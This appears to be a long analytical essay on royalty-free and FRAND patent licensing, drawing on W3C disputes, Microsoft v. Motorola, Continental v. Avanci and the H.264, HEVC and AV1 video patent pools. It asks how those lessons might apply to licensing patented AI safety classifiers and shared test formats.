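A recent dispute with Apple involved the Open Screen Application Protocol, a draft standard for showing web content on a second device, such as a television. W3C's *Second Screen Working Group Patent Advisory Group (PAG)* (2025) lists the 20 claims in three US patents that Apple excluded on 1 May 2025. The W3C launched an advisory group in September 2025, and the group approved its findings on 24 August 2026, almost 16 months after Apple's exclusion.

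W3C's *Report from the Second Screen Working Group PAG* (2026) compares Apple's patent claims with the draft standard. One claim covers an accessory that sends a media player at least two items from a list of ten, including its name, serial number and firmware version. The draft uses only one of the ten, the name, so a device can follow it without infringing the claim. The group dismissed ten of the 20 claims on this basis. For the other ten, it cited a Microsoft patent dating from 2003 and a Sony MiniDisc player that went on sale in April 2004. If this older technology already did what Apple's claims describe, the claims were not new and the patent office should not have granted them.

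The group recommended that work on the standard continue unchanged. Its findings do not bind a court, and the group warned readers not to treat its report as legal advice. Many of the companies represented in such a group also want to use the standard for free, which gives them a reason to find that a patent doesn't apply. In this case the risk should soon disappear, because Apple's patents expire in 2027.

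The procedure can also lead to a simple technical fix. Apple had excluded many more patent claims from an earlier version of the protocol, but a slight change to the draft removed most of Apple's concerns.

### Eolas and patents held by outsiders

The W3C's policy cannot make patent owners license their patents if they never joined the working group. The University of California owned a patent on running outside programs, such as video players, inside a web page, and licensed it exclusively to a small company called Eolas. In August 2003 a jury found that Microsoft's Internet Explorer infringed the patent and awarded $1.47 per copy, or $520.6 million, according to Patently-O's *Appeals Court Orders New Trial in $500 Million Microsoft-Eolas Web Browser Case* (2005). The judge upheld the verdict in January 2004 and granted a permanent injunction against Microsoft, according to Stanford CIS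 (2004), a research centre on internet law.

The feature had been part of the HTML standard since the web's early days. The W3C set up an advisory group, still under its earlier rules. Its *HTML Patent Advisory Group (PAG)* (2003) lists participants from companies including Microsoft, AOL, Nokia and Adobe, but none from Eolas. The new policy would not have helped, because Eolas had made no promise under it.

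The group's remaining option was to challenge the patent itself. In October 2003 the W3C asked the US patent office to re-examine it, the W3C's first such request. It argued that the patent differed from acknowledged earlier browsers only in displaying the outside program's content in the same window as the rest of the page. The W3C submitted earlier publications that it said already described this feature.

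Berners-Lee warned that the patent would hurt people who had never infringed it. If browser makers removed the feature, web publishers would have to rewrite existing pages that used it. W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Presents US Patent Office with Evidence Invalidating Eolas* (2003) put the number of historically important pages affected in the millions, many of which earned no money to pay for the work. Such costs make hold-up possible, because the patent owner can demand a price that reflects the cost of changing all those pages as well as the value of the invention.

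The patent office upheld the patent after re-examining it, Out-Law reported, but an appeals court gave Microsoft a new trial in March 2005. Eolas later sued Amazon, Google and Walmart over another patent on interactive web content, which traced back to a 1994 filing. The Federal Circuit rejected that patent in *Eolas Technologies Incorporated v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Stoll, 2024) because interacting with data objects on the web is an abstract idea. The court applied the *Alice* test, which Recentive's machine-learning patents also failed. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Eolas's appeal in October 2024, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Eolas Technologies Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2024), more than 21 years after the verdict against Microsoft.

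A group of AI developers that promised each other free patent licences would face the same problem. A university, or a firm that only owns patents, could stay out of the group, wait for everyone to adopt a method covered by its patents, and then sue.

### Shared formats and rival classifiers

If the imaginary developer wants regulators and other companies to read the results from its test software, they all need to agree on a file format, which might record the version of the model, the prompts and the grade for each answer. A format that only one company can read would be useless for this, even if it were better designed. Similarly, the reviewers in the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange could compare failures much more easily if every member's incident reports described them in the same way.

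The W3C's approach suits this kind of problem. If a rival owned a patent on linking each grade to the exact version of the safeguards running at the time, and the draft format required this link, nobody could produce a valid file without infringing, so the claim would be essential. If the rival joined the working group, it would have 150 days from the first public draft to exclude the claim from royalty-free licensing. If it did, the group could drop the link or find another way to record the same information before companies had built software around the link. Otherwise, everyone could use the invention in the format for free.

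The rival might have good reasons to agree, as IBM did with WSDL. If it sells testing services, a common format lets it work with more customers, which could easily be worth more than a fee for each file.

The promise would not cover everything inside the test software, though. Two programs can produce identical files while grading answers differently, so a patent on a grading method would not be essential to the format, and its owner could still charge for it.

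Companies' classifiers do not need to work the same way. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard work quite differently, and a company can choose either one without making its chatbot incompatible with anyone else's. If the imaginary developer patents a new way of training classifiers, rivals can keep training theirs the old way.

Whether a patent is essential under the W3C's test does not depend on how well the alternatives work. For example, a patented method might catch 95% of attacks and an older one 70%. As long as a company can comply with the standard using the older method, the patent is not essential and its owner has no duty to license it. A W3C-style promise would therefore leave out the patent that matters most for safety, because the higher detection rate is the reason to share the method.

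Requiring the patented method itself would probably not fix this under the W3C's definition, which counts only architectural and interoperability requirements. Another standards body could write a broader definition, but requiring a single method would stop developers from switching to a better one when attackers adapted. It would also give attackers only one type of defence to study.

A performance target would give developers more freedom. The standard might require classifiers to catch 90% of a set of test attacks. If the patented method were the only known way to do that when the draft came out, the patent might count as essential under a definition that covered performance. If a second patented method could also reach 90% by that date, neither patent would be essential, even if both owners refused to license them.

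The format of the messages a classifier sends to the system it protects does resemble a web standard. If every classifier reported its decisions in the same format, a newspaper could replace the classifier in its chatbot without rewriting the surrounding software. Companies could reasonably agree to license patents on that format for free. Rivals would still need a separate licence to train their own classifiers by the patented method.

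## Wi-Fi and video patents in court: what a FRAND promise requires

The inventor of such a training method may want payment for it. FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) terms allow the patent owner to charge, but the owner must promise to license everyone who follows the standard. The standards bodies behind Wi-Fi and the H.264 video format accept such promises but have declined to define "reasonable". When Microsoft and Motorola disagreed about what was reasonable, a US judge had to work out a price.

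### Motorola's demand

Motorola owned patents required by the Wi-Fi standard and the H.264 video standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) wrote the Wi-Fi standard, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, developed H.264 with two other bodies. Under the ITU's policy, a patent owner can license for free, license on FRAND terms or refuse. If it refuses, the standard must not depend on the patent. Motorola promised both organisations that it would license its patents on FRAND terms.

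In October 2010 Motorola sent Microsoft two letters, one offering a licence to its Wi-Fi patents and the other to its H.264 patents. Each licence would cost 2.25% of the price of the finished product, such as an Xbox console. Motorola also wanted a licence to Microsoft's patents on the same standards. Microsoft sued for breach of contract eleven days after the second letter.

In *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013), Judge James Robart of the Western District of Washington heard eighteen witnesses and set the rates. An Xbox typically sold for $200 to $400, so the table uses an assumed price of $300.

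| Patents | Motorola's opening demand | Rate the court set | Range the court considered FRAND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wi-Fi | $6.75 | 3.471 cents | 0.8 to 19.5 cents |
| H.264 | $6.75 | 0.555 cents | 0.555 to 16.389 cents |
| Both | $13.50 | 4.026 cents | 1.355 to 35.889 cents |

Motorola had asked for more than 300 times what the court thought the patents were worth. That did not automatically break its promise, because Robart had ruled that an opening offer only has to be made in good faith, as long as a FRAND licence eventually follows. A jury would decide whether Motorola had acted in good faith, and it needed the court's figures to compare with Motorola's offer.

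### How the court reached four cents

Robart imagined Microsoft and Motorola negotiating reasonably, with both sides aware of Motorola's promise. US courts often set damages in ordinary patent cases by imagining a negotiation, using a list of fifteen factors from a 1970 dispute over plywood. Robart adapted the list because an owner that has promised FRAND terms can't keep an invention to itself or charge a competitor extra, as an ordinary patent owner can.

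Robart also excluded any value that came from the standard itself. Engineers might choose between two almost equally good ways to encode a signal. Once millions of devices use the chosen method, the owner of a patent on it has enormous bargaining power, even though the invention is only slightly better than the alternative. Microsoft wanted the royalty to equal the value of that small improvement. Robart thought the comparison was relevant but hard to turn into a formula, because replacing one part of a standard can force changes elsewhere.

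Robart then assessed how much Motorola's patents contributed to each standard and to Microsoft's products. Nearly all of Motorola's H.264 patents concerned interlaced video, an old technique that sends half of each picture at a time and that modern screens don't use. The Xbox used only 11 of the 24 patents that Motorola said were essential to Wi-Fi, and Robart found that each of the 11 contributed very little. Telenor, the company that contributed most to H.264, had chosen not to patent its work.

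Robart then looked for comparable licences. Motorola offered several of its own deals as evidence, including one with RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry phone, but Robart rejected them all. The RIM deal settled a lawsuit and also covered Motorola's much stronger mobile-phone patents, and it did not show how much RIM was paying for Wi-Fi or video. Other licences mostly covered patents that had expired before Motorola wrote to Microsoft.

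For H.264, Robart relied on a patent pool with 26 owners. If Motorola and the other known outsiders had joined, Motorola's share would have been 0.185 cents per unit. Pool members also get to use one another's patents, and Robart valued that access at twice the royalties, which brought the total to 0.555 cents. He based this valuation on a blog post in which a Microsoft executive wrote that the company paid the pool about twice as much as it received. This is weak evidence for tripling a rate, but Robart had no other relevant evidence.

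For Wi-Fi, Robart took the average of three figures:

- 6.114 cents, from a smaller Wi-Fi patent pool, including the same allowance for access to other members' patents;
- 3.5 cents, from the chipmaker Marvell, which paid the chip designer ARM 1% of the price of each $3 to $4 Wi-Fi chip for patents and design know-how;
- 0.8 cents, from a consultancy's 2003 valuation of Motorola's patents, which Robart divided by 25 because it had greatly exaggerated their importance.

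The average is 3.471 cents, but the evidence was much less precise than three decimal places suggest. The top of the Wi-Fi range is 24 times the bottom. A FRAND promise can therefore rule out an extreme demand and still leave a lot for the two sides to dispute.

### Hold-up, stacking and delay

Motorola's own economic expert, Richard Schmalensee, agreed that FRAND promises exist to deal with hold-up, the extra amount a patent owner can charge once users are locked in. *Royalty stacking* makes the problem worse because a manufacturer has to pay every owner's fee, even if each may look affordable alone.

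At least 92 organisations owned patents essential to Wi-Fi. Motorola's licensing expert calculated that, after subtracting the value of Microsoft's patents, Motorola was asking for 1.15% to 1.73% of the price of an Xbox. If all 92 owners had asked for the same rate, the royalties for Wi-Fi alone would have been 106% to 159% of the console's price.

Motorola replied that royalty stacking had not stopped either standard from spreading. Robart answered that other owners' restraint did not excuse Motorola. That defeats Motorola's defence, but Motorola was right about the wider market, where both standards had become very popular despite depending on thousands of patents. Motorola had taken a different view of stacking when it expected to pay royalties itself. In 2003, during talks about the H.264 pool, it argued for annual caps on royalties. In 2006 it joined Nokia and Ericsson in warning a European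 standards body that combined royalties were often too high.

Motorola also asked courts to stop Microsoft from selling products that used the patents. A German court sided with Motorola, but Robart had already barred Motorola from enforcing any such order. Microsoft had meanwhile moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands to protect its sales. In September 2013 the jury found that Motorola had broken its promises and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, including $11.49 million for the move. In July 2015, almost five years after Motorola's letters, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) upheld the verdict in an opinion that WIPO reproduces.

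Patent owners have the opposite complaint, often called *hold-out*. A manufacturer can start using a patented technology without a licence, dispute the price for years and finally pay roughly what it would have owed at the start. The threat of an injunction (a court order to stop selling) gives the manufacturer a reason to settle sooner, so removing that threat can encourage delay.

One remedy is a deadline, which gives a customer time to bargain but stops it from delaying indefinitely and keeping the same offer. In *Continental Automotive Systems, Inc. v. Nokia Corporation* (Cook, 2023), a Delaware judge described an agreement in which Nokia promised licences to customers of the chipmaker Qualcomm. A customer could lose its right to those terms if it still hadn't signed after at least a year of good-faith negotiation by Nokia.

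### What "non-discriminatory" means

A FRAND promise most clearly requires a patent owner to license its competitors. According to the Ninth Circuit, the owner cannot refuse a license to a manufacturer that commits to paying the FRAND rate.

A FRAND promise does not always require a patent owner to charge similar companies the same price. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), Huawei argued that it should get terms as good as those Samsung had obtained. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the patent owner had to offer a fair price to companies in Huawei's position but did not have to match the lowest price it had ever accepted.

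Volume discounts can also favour large companies. The Wi-Fi pool that Robart used as evidence applied the same schedule to everyone, but it charged 55 cents per device to a company making up to 500,000 devices a year and 5 cents to one making more than 40 million. If the owner of a screening method used a similar schedule, a start-up could pay far more per prompt than the biggest AI developers.

### Continental v. Avanci: who can demand a licence?

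A modern car connects to mobile networks through a control unit. A supplier such as Continental makes the unit, and a carmaker such as Daimler installs it. Either company could take a licence to the patents it uses, but Avanci, a licensing agent for Nokia, Sharp and other owners of cellular patents, offered licences only to carmakers.

Continental wanted its own license. In a lawsuit filed in 2019, it argued that Avanci's $15 charge would exceed its profit on a $100 control unit, according to BloombergQuint's *Qualcomm-Nokia Group Wins Dismissal of Lawsuit by Auto Supplier*. Continental's customers commonly required it to cover any patent fees they owed for its products, so it could have to pay fees it hadn't negotiated.

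Continental claimed that the refusal violated US antitrust law. The trial judge dismissed the case and wrote that a patent owner may charge different customers different prices without breaking that law. The US Justice Department had argued that breaking a FRAND promise was a matter for contract law.

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, initially went further, holding in February 2022 that Continental had suffered no injury that would entitle it to sue, according to Justia's summary of *Continental Automotive Systems v. Avanci, LLC* (2022). In a passage that JD Supra quotes, the court also saw no evidence that the standards bodies had meant to require licences at several levels of the supply chain. The court thought it was enough that carmakers could get licences.

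Syrett and Katz (2022) criticised this reading in *5th Circ. Antitrust Ruling Misinterprets FRAND's Purpose*. Syrett had represented Intel, Dell and other technology companies in the Motorola appeal. Kallay (2022) defended the reading in *Continental v Avanci*, pointing out that the Ninth Circuit had already rejected a similar challenge to Qualcomm's refusal to license rival chipmakers.

In June 2022 the Fifth Circuit withdrew its first opinion, as Shearman's *Round 2* reported. The replacement, *Continental Automotive Systems v. Avanci* (2022), briefly upholds the dismissal of the antitrust claims and leaves out the discussion of who can benefit from a FRAND promise. It generally does not count as precedent.

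Continental had also sued Nokia in Delaware for breach of contract. In January 2023 the judge allowed most of that case to continue, without deciding whether Nokia owed Continental a licence. Continental's campaign ended in 2024 without success, according to ip fray, a website that covers patent disputes.

Nokia filed ten patent suits against Daimler in Germany in 2019, and a Düsseldorf court referred one of them to the EU Court of Justice, which could have decided the question for Europe. But Daimler took a licence in June 2021 and the companies settled before the court ruled. Managing IP's *Daimler-Nokia deal is nail in component-level tyre* predicted that other opponents of licensing only the final manufacturer would find it hard to continue.

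Safety tools can pass through a similar chain. A specialist company might train a screening classifier, a cloud provider might host it and a newspaper might use it in a chatbot. The specialist would want its own licence so that it could sell the classifier without exposing its customers to patent claims, but the patent owner might prefer to charge whichever company earned the most. A FRAND promise for safety tools would therefore need to specify who can ask for a licence.

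### FRAND law in late 2026

No statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a formula for FRAND rates. Judges set them case by case, and courts differ over how much pressure a patent owner can put on a user.

In the United States, patent users have had more success with contract law than with antitrust law. The Ninth Circuit accepted both Robart's method and the jury's finding that Motorola broke its promise by requesting injunctions. But courts don't have to use that method, and the Federal Circuit held in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014) that they should fit the factors to the facts of each case and to the actual promise. US courts have no absolute rule against injunctions on standard-essential patents, though an owner that has promised to accept money will often find it hard to show that money isn't enough.

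The main EU rules come from *Huawei v ZTE*, a 2015 decision of the EU Court of Justice. Before a patent owner with a dominant market position seeks an injunction, it must warn the user and, if the user is willing to take a licence, make a specific written offer. The user must respond promptly and without delaying tactics. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would have created a public register of standard-essential patents and a procedure for estimating FRAND rates before most lawsuits. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

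**United Kingdom.** *Unwired Planet* also confirmed that British courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence. If a company infringes a valid British patent and refuses those terms, the court can stop it from selling the infringing products in the UK. In 2023 the Patents Court in London described an international dispute between Nokia and the Chinese phone maker Oppo as being of a "generally familiar" kind. In *Panasonic v Xiaomi* (2024), the Court of Appeal declared that a willing owner in Panasonic's position would grant a temporary licence until the court had set the final terms.

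### Pricing a screening classifier

Suppose the imaginary developer patents its new training method and offers it on FRAND terms. Robart's approach depended on a standard, a unit to count and some comparable licences, and all three would be hard to find here.

Companies can train their classifiers in different ways, so the method probably wouldn't be essential to any standard. But the IEEE's definition of "essential" includes optional parts of a standard, so it could still cover the method if a screening standard included it as an option. The definition also takes into account whether an alternative was commercially feasible when the IEEE approved the standard, so a very expensive alternative might not count.

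Patent holders can make a licensing promise without a standard, though. Robart treated Motorola's commitments as contracts with the IEEE and the ITU that Microsoft could enforce as a user of the standards. An AI industry body could collect similar commitments on a list of named safety patents and state that any developer can enforce them. It would have to define who qualifies, because there would be no standard whose users it could refer to.

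The choice of unit would affect how companies use the classifier as well as what they pay:

| Unit | How the bill grows | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | With every prompt or answer screened | A one-line question costs as much as a long document, and companies save money by screening less |
| Token (a word or part of a word) | With the amount of text screened | Long tasks by AI agents become expensive to monitor |
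| Model | With each model the classifier protects | A start-up pays as much as a giant, and companies can argue about what counts as a new model |
| Revenue | With the licensee's sales | Free models owe nothing, while successful products pay for features that have nothing to do with screening |

Marvell's head of intellectual property litigation, Jennifer Ochs, explained the problem with basing a royalty on the price of the finished product. The same $3 Wi-Fi chip might go into a games console or an $80,000 Audi. A 1% royalty on the car would be $800, about 267 times the price of the chip, even though the chip did the same job in both. Robart agreed that the royalty should depend on the importance of the patent and change little, if at all, with the price of the console.

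The same choice would matter for AI. A chatbot company might have $10 billion in annual revenue and screen a billion prompts a day. A royalty of 2.25% of revenue, modeled on Motorola's demand, would cost it $225 million a year. If commercial screening costs a tenth of a cent per prompt and the patent owner gets 1% of that, as ARM did with Marvell's chips, the royalty would be $3.65 million a year. A court following Robart would probably start from the price of screening.

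Even this smaller fee would rise with every prompt, as would the usage-based royalty that Kasap proposes for a pool of AI patents. An annual cap would help, because a chatbot company that had reached it could screen more prompts without paying the patent owner more. RIM's licence from Motorola had such a cap, and RIM's phone sales alone were enough to reach it, so extra devices added nothing to the bill. But a cap set for the largest companies would not help a start-up that never reached it.

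Comparable licences for AI safety patents would be hard to find. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are available for free, but that doesn't show what a company would pay an inventor who wanted a return. Robart assumed Motorola wanted one, because otherwise the FRAND rate would have fallen to zero. Broad cross-licences between large technology companies would have the same defect as RIM's, since nobody could tell how much of the price was for safety patents. The price of a commercial moderation service might be the best starting point, but the court would have to separate the value of the patent from the cost of computing, software and support.

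A FRAND rate based on an imagined negotiation between two companies could be much lower than the invention's value to the public. If the patented classifier catches 95% of attacks and the best alternative catches 70%, a licensee might pay for the improvement because it expects fewer lawsuits and less bad publicity. But much of the benefit of blocking a request for help with a weapon goes to people who have no part in the negotiation. A low rate would help the method spread but give companies less reason to fund the research.

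### What FRAND adds to a free licence

Payment matters most to an inventor that has no AI products to sell. A large developer might give away a safety patent because safer AI products are good for its business. Microsoft took a similar view of H.264. It didn't expect significant revenue from its patents in the pool, and it wanted low fees so that video would play easily on Windows. A university laboratory or a small safety company can't recover its research costs from sales of AI products. Robart worried that if courts set FRAND rates too low, owners of valuable patents would stay away from shared standards and develop their own.

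A FRAND promise also entitles rivals to a licence, which many free licences do not. Meta, for example, can refuse Llama Guard 4 to the very largest companies. If Meta had promised FRAND terms on a patent covering the classifier, it could charge those companies but could not turn them away. Royalty-free licensing can guarantee the same right, since the W3C requires its participants to license competitors and does not let them charge.

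An AI developer could improve on Motorola's promise by publishing its maximum price and the unit it would charge for before rivals adopted the method. Many standards bodies avoid discussing prices for fear of antitrust lawsuits, but a patent owner can announce its own price without negotiating it with competitors. The owner could also promise not to seek an injunction against anyone willing to pay. An injunction could force a chatbot company to switch off a safeguard while the chatbot stayed online, whereas one against a console maker keeps the product off the shelves.

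## Video compression: per-unit royalties against a royalty-free rival

Video patent pools publish their prices, which makes it possible to compare how different fees affect the use of similar technology. A video format is a set of rules for compressing video so that any phone or television can play it. H.264, the format in the Motorola case, is the oldest of the three main ones. HEVC came later and needs less data for the same picture. AV1 does the same job, and the group of technology companies that released it in 2018 charges nothing for it.

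### H.264: one main pool

Most of the patents that H.264 requires are in a single pool. MPEG LA ran it until 2023, when Via Licensing Alliance (Via LA) took over. At the time of the Motorola case, a manufacturer paid nothing on its first 100,000 devices each year, 20 cents each on the next 4.9 million and 10 cents each after that, up to $6.5 million a year.

Streaming services paid less. Under Via LA's schedule, a subscription service with more than 100,000 subscribers owed between $25,000 and $100,000 a year, and internet video that was free to watch carried no royalty. MPEG LA had promised in August 2010 that free video would stay exempt for the life of the licence. According to Streaming Media's *H.264 Streaming Fees*, many people saw that promise as a response to Google, which had given away a rival format, VP8. If they were right, VP8 saved money even for companies that didn't use it.

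Via LA changed the streaming fees in 2026. A subscription service with at least 100 million subscribers now has a list price of $4.5 million a year, 45 times the old maximum, while services in the smallest category pay $100,000. The new prices apply only to companies that had no licence at the end of 2025. Via LA told Streaming Media that it had contacted unlicensed companies during 2025 to offer them the old terms, but it made no public announcement, and some may have missed the offer.

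The increase came as many of the H.264 patents were expiring. Jim Harlan, a patent licensing lawyer, told Streaming Media that FRAND terms don't require a price to fall as patents expire, but that a sharp increase late in a format's life is more likely to attract scrutiny. Via LA justified its price by noting that H.264 still dominates streaming worldwide. That dominance explains why Via LA can charge so much, but the argument would carry little weight under Judge Robart's method in the Motorola case, because he excluded value that came from the standard itself.

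### HEVC: several bills for one format

HEVC's patent owners never agreed on a single pool. For years Access Advance and Via LA each ran one, and many patent owners and manufacturers complained of fragmentation, as ip fray's *Access Advance acquires Via Licensing Alliance’s HEVC, VVC patent pools* reported. Dolby, Philips and Mitsubishi had stakes in both companies. In December 2025 Access Advance (2025) announced that it had bought Via LA's HEVC programme and said the purchase would simplify licensing. It now runs both pools but still licenses them separately, at separate prices.

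The table shows the list prices for a company that sells 10 million phones a year in the United States. The HEVC figures come from Access Advance's *HEVC Advance Program Overview* (2026) and VCL Advance's *HEVC/VVC License Fees*, the price list for the programme that Via LA used to run.

| Licence | Free allowance | Fee per phone | Annual cap | Bill for 10 million phones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
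| H.264 (2011–2015 prices) | 100,000 units | 20 cents, then 10 cents | $6.5 million | $1.48 million |
| HEVC Advance (from July 2026) | $25,000 credit | 50 cents | $45 million for mobile devices | $4.98 million |
| VCL Advance | 100,000 units | 30 cents | $30 million | $2.97 million |
| AV1 (from the companies behind it) | Everything | Nothing | None | Nothing |

The two HEVC licences together cost $7.9 million, more than five times the H.264 bill. The real total would be lower if some patents appear in both pools, because Access Advance has a policy on duplicate royalties. HEVC Advance charges more for televisions than for phones, up to $1.50 for an expensive 4K set. A licensee that breaks the terms pays about a third more and loses the cap.

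HEVC Advance's *Royalty Rate Structure for Trademark Licensees In-Compliance* (2018) lists a royalty of 40 cents per phone, plus extra fees for advanced features. Rates for new licensees were due to rise by 25% at the start of 2026, but Access Advance postponed the increase for six months, according to its *Provides New Licensees the Opportunity to Join at Current Royalty Rates* (2026). Companies that signed by 30 June keep the old rates until the end of 2030.

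Like Via LA's new streaming fees, this increase penalises companies that put off taking a licence. It also makes a phone maker founded in 2027 pay more than its established competitors for the same patents, even though it never delayed taking a licence. After the *Unwired Planet* ruling, FRAND terms may well allow this.

HEVC Advance doesn't charge for streaming. It dropped its fees for distributing content on 13 March 2018, about two weeks before the release of AV1, a royalty-free format, according to a footnote in *Intervener's written case*, a court submission by the MPA, the film studios' trade body. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AV1's approaching release put pressure on the fees.

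Access Advance has since set up a separate pool for streaming services. The two or three largest services would pay up to $5.25 million a month, or $63 million a year, according to Streaming Media's *Access Advance Reveals Royalty Rates for Video Streaming Services*. The smallest would pay nothing. Another pool, Avanci Video, asks for 1.6% to 2% of revenue or 12 to 15 cents per user per month. Streaming Media estimated that fees like these could cost a major platform more than $100 million a year.

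### Fees and adoption

Even small fees can make a manufacturer disable a feature. In early 2026 HP and Dell were shipping computers with HEVC disabled, after the royalty had apparently risen from 20 to 24 cents per device, according to Streaming Media's *NAB 2026 Via LA and the Future of NDI|HX*. Buyers could pay $1 for an app that restored it.

Four cents is trivial next to the price of a laptop, but disabling HEVC saves a manufacturer the whole 24 cents on every machine, including those whose owners would never have played an HEVC video. The hardware could already handle the format, so without the royalty it would have cost almost nothing to leave it on. The report doesn't include the companies' explanation, so the fee may not have been their only reason.

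However, H.264 carries more streaming video than any other format despite its royalties, according to Via LA. It had a head start of many years, and almost every device can play it. Netflix, which helped create AV1, said in December 2025 that the format accounted for about 30% of its streaming. *Combined Access Advance, Via LA codec pools could fend off AV1 threat* (Ritti, 2025) described AV1 as gaining ground with the big streaming platforms and chipmakers.

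A royalty-free format also saves a manufacturer little money while customers still expect devices to play the paid ones. The maker of a phone that plays H.264 and HEVC owes fees for both, whether or not the phone also plays AV1. Amazon, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all backed AV1, and all four are among the hundreds of licensees VCL Advance lists.

### The AV1 licence

The companies behind AV1, which belong to the Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia), adopted a patent licence meant to fulfil the same kind of royalty-free promise that the W3C requires, according to AOMedia's *License* page. Under the *Alliance for Open Media Patent License 1.0*, every company with a duty to license lets anyone in the world use its patents' "necessary claims" in AV1 products, permanently and for free.

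Necessary claims include those essential under the W3C's definition. AOMedia added any claim that its own published AV1 software infringes, even if there is another way to comply.

An AI industry body could use the same device to close a gap in the W3C's approach. If the body's reference program for training classifiers used the imaginary developer's patented method, the free licence would cover that method even though rivals could train their classifiers without it. The developer would have to be a member or a licensee, and the body would have to define which products the licence covered. AOMedia's licence, for example, covers only software and hardware that compress or play AV1 video.

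The licence's reciprocity condition requires anyone who makes, sells or distributes an AV1 product to license their own necessary patent claims to everyone else on the same terms. Companies that only use somebody else's AV1 software are exempt. The condition spreads the free licence well beyond AOMedia's members, because each manufacturer that accepts it becomes a licensor too.

The AV1 licence also has a defensive-termination clause. A company that sues anyone on the grounds that an AV1 product infringes its necessary claims immediately loses the patent licences it received. Unlike Apache 2.0, the AV1 licence lets a company countersue after being sued over AV1. A company may also sue to enforce the licence itself.

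These conditions put pressure on companies that make AV1 products and need the members' patents, but not on firms that only own patents.

Some companies that do make products have refused the terms. Qualcomm's phone chips can play AV1, but *Universal Royalty-Free Reciprocity* (Eltzroth and Dini, 2026) reports that the company announced it had not accepted the licence and reserved all its rights. Dolby published its own statement. The W3C's rules let a company decline a free licence by stating clearly that it refuses, whereas AOMedia's text doesn't mention refusal and treats anyone who exercises the rights as a licensee.

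If Qualcomm is right that it can refuse, it can charge for its AV1 patents, but it has no license to use the patents of Google, Microsoft and the other members. Either side could then sue the other, so both have a reason not to sue first.

AOMedia clarified its policy in May 2023, on the day the European Commission closed a preliminary investigation into it without taking action. It said that members and licensees may also negotiate other FRAND terms, and that a company that doesn't want the free licence may ask for them. Eltzroth and Dini take this as further evidence that AV1 isn't really royalty-free. Their reading goes too far, because members still have to offer the free licence, and anyone who accepts it doesn't have to pay them. The clarification mostly helps companies that own AV1 patents and would rather pay and receive royalties than license their patents for free. Dini also has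 a stake in the argument, as the founder of Sisvel, which sells a licence for AV1.

### The companies that want payment for AV1

AOMedia can waive royalties only on patents owned by companies bound by its licence. In April 2019, about a year after AV1's release, it objected to another organisation's plan for a paid AV1 licence (*The Alliance for Open Media Statement*, 2019). Sisvel's *AV1 Sublicense Agreement* now covers phones, televisions, computers and other consumer devices. Access Advance's streaming pool covers AV1, HEVC and two other formats (*Video Distribution Patent Pool*). The price of the pool's licence depends on the size of the service, so a company might not save anything on it by switching from HEVC to AV1.

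In March 2026, Dolby, which licenses patents through Access Advance, sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in Delaware and Brazil. TechSpot's *Dolby sues Snap over video compression patent claims* reported that the US complaint accused Snap of infringing four patents by using HEVC and AV1. In a passage of the complaint that appears in Slashdot's *AV1's Open, Royalty-Free Promise In Question As Dolby Sues Snapchat Over Codec* (2026), Dolby argued that many basic video patents were older than AV1 and that AV1 uses technology also found in HEVC.

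In announcing the case, Access Advance (2026) stressed that Dolby had made no promise about AV1, either royalty-free or FRAND. According to Streaming Learning Center's *When There's No FRAND*, this matters beyond Snap because, if Dolby is right, a court setting a royalty for the AV1 patents would not have to keep it within FRAND limits. Dolby also asked for injunctions in both countries.

A company can therefore face a greater legal risk with a free format than with a paid one. Microsoft could hold Motorola to its FRAND promise on H.264, but Snap may have no such promise to rely on. A royalty-free policy can increase this risk if it deters companies that depend on royalties from joining, because they would have made at least a FRAND promise in an ordinary standards body.

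In June 2026 Dolby added more patents to its US case against Snap, according to *Dolby ratchets up the pressure on Snap* (Ritti, 2026). Snap has sued Dolby and Access Advance in Britain, according to a patent newsletter article by michael7924, *VDP Pool Faces First Challenge as Snap Sues Dolby, Access Advance*.

Roku and then Meta chose instead to pay for licences from the streaming pool, according to the newsletter. Meta belongs to AOMedia, so one of AV1's sponsors now pays a pool whose licence covers AV1. However, Meta may have signed mainly for HEVC, and a settlement with a pool doesn't establish that the patents are valid or that AV1 infringes them.

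AV1's successor, AV2, is likely to face the same problem. AOMedia released the AV2 specification in 2026, promising 30% better compression than AV1 at no charge (TechSpot, *AV2 promises 30% better compression than AV1 and costs nothing to use*, 2026). In August, Access Advance (2026) invited patent owners to discuss a pool for AV1 and AV2 devices and software.

A sponsor can sometimes remove the threat for everyone. After MPEG LA began assembling a paid patent pool for VP8, Google took a licence from it in 2013 that allowed Google to sublicense other users. This kept VP8 free for them, but only because Google had enough money and interest in the format, and MPEG LA was willing to make a deal.

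### How the type of fee changes use

Economists have studied the choice between royalties and fixed fees since the 1980s. In *Fees Versus Royalties and the Private Value of a Patent* (1986), Morton Kamien and Yair Tauman modelled an inventor that licenses a cost-saving invention to competing manufacturers and sells no products itself.

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8. If the inventor charges a royalty of $2 per unit, each unit still costs manufacturers $10, so the price and the quantity sold stay the same. If the inventor charges a fixed fee instead, each extra unit costs $8, and competition pushes the price down. Kamien and Tauman found that the inventor also earned more from fixed fees.

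The result changes when the inventor competes with its licensees, as most AI developers would. In *Fee Versus Royalty Licensing in a Cournot Duopoly Model* (1998), X. Henry Wang found that such an inventor earns more from a royalty than from a fixed fee, because the royalty raises its rival's costs but not its own. In *On the Licensing of Innovations* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found that one of two competitors would often license a minor invention to the other for a fixed fee but would keep a major one to itself. So if a safeguard gave its owner a big commercial advantage, the owner might not want to license it on any terms.

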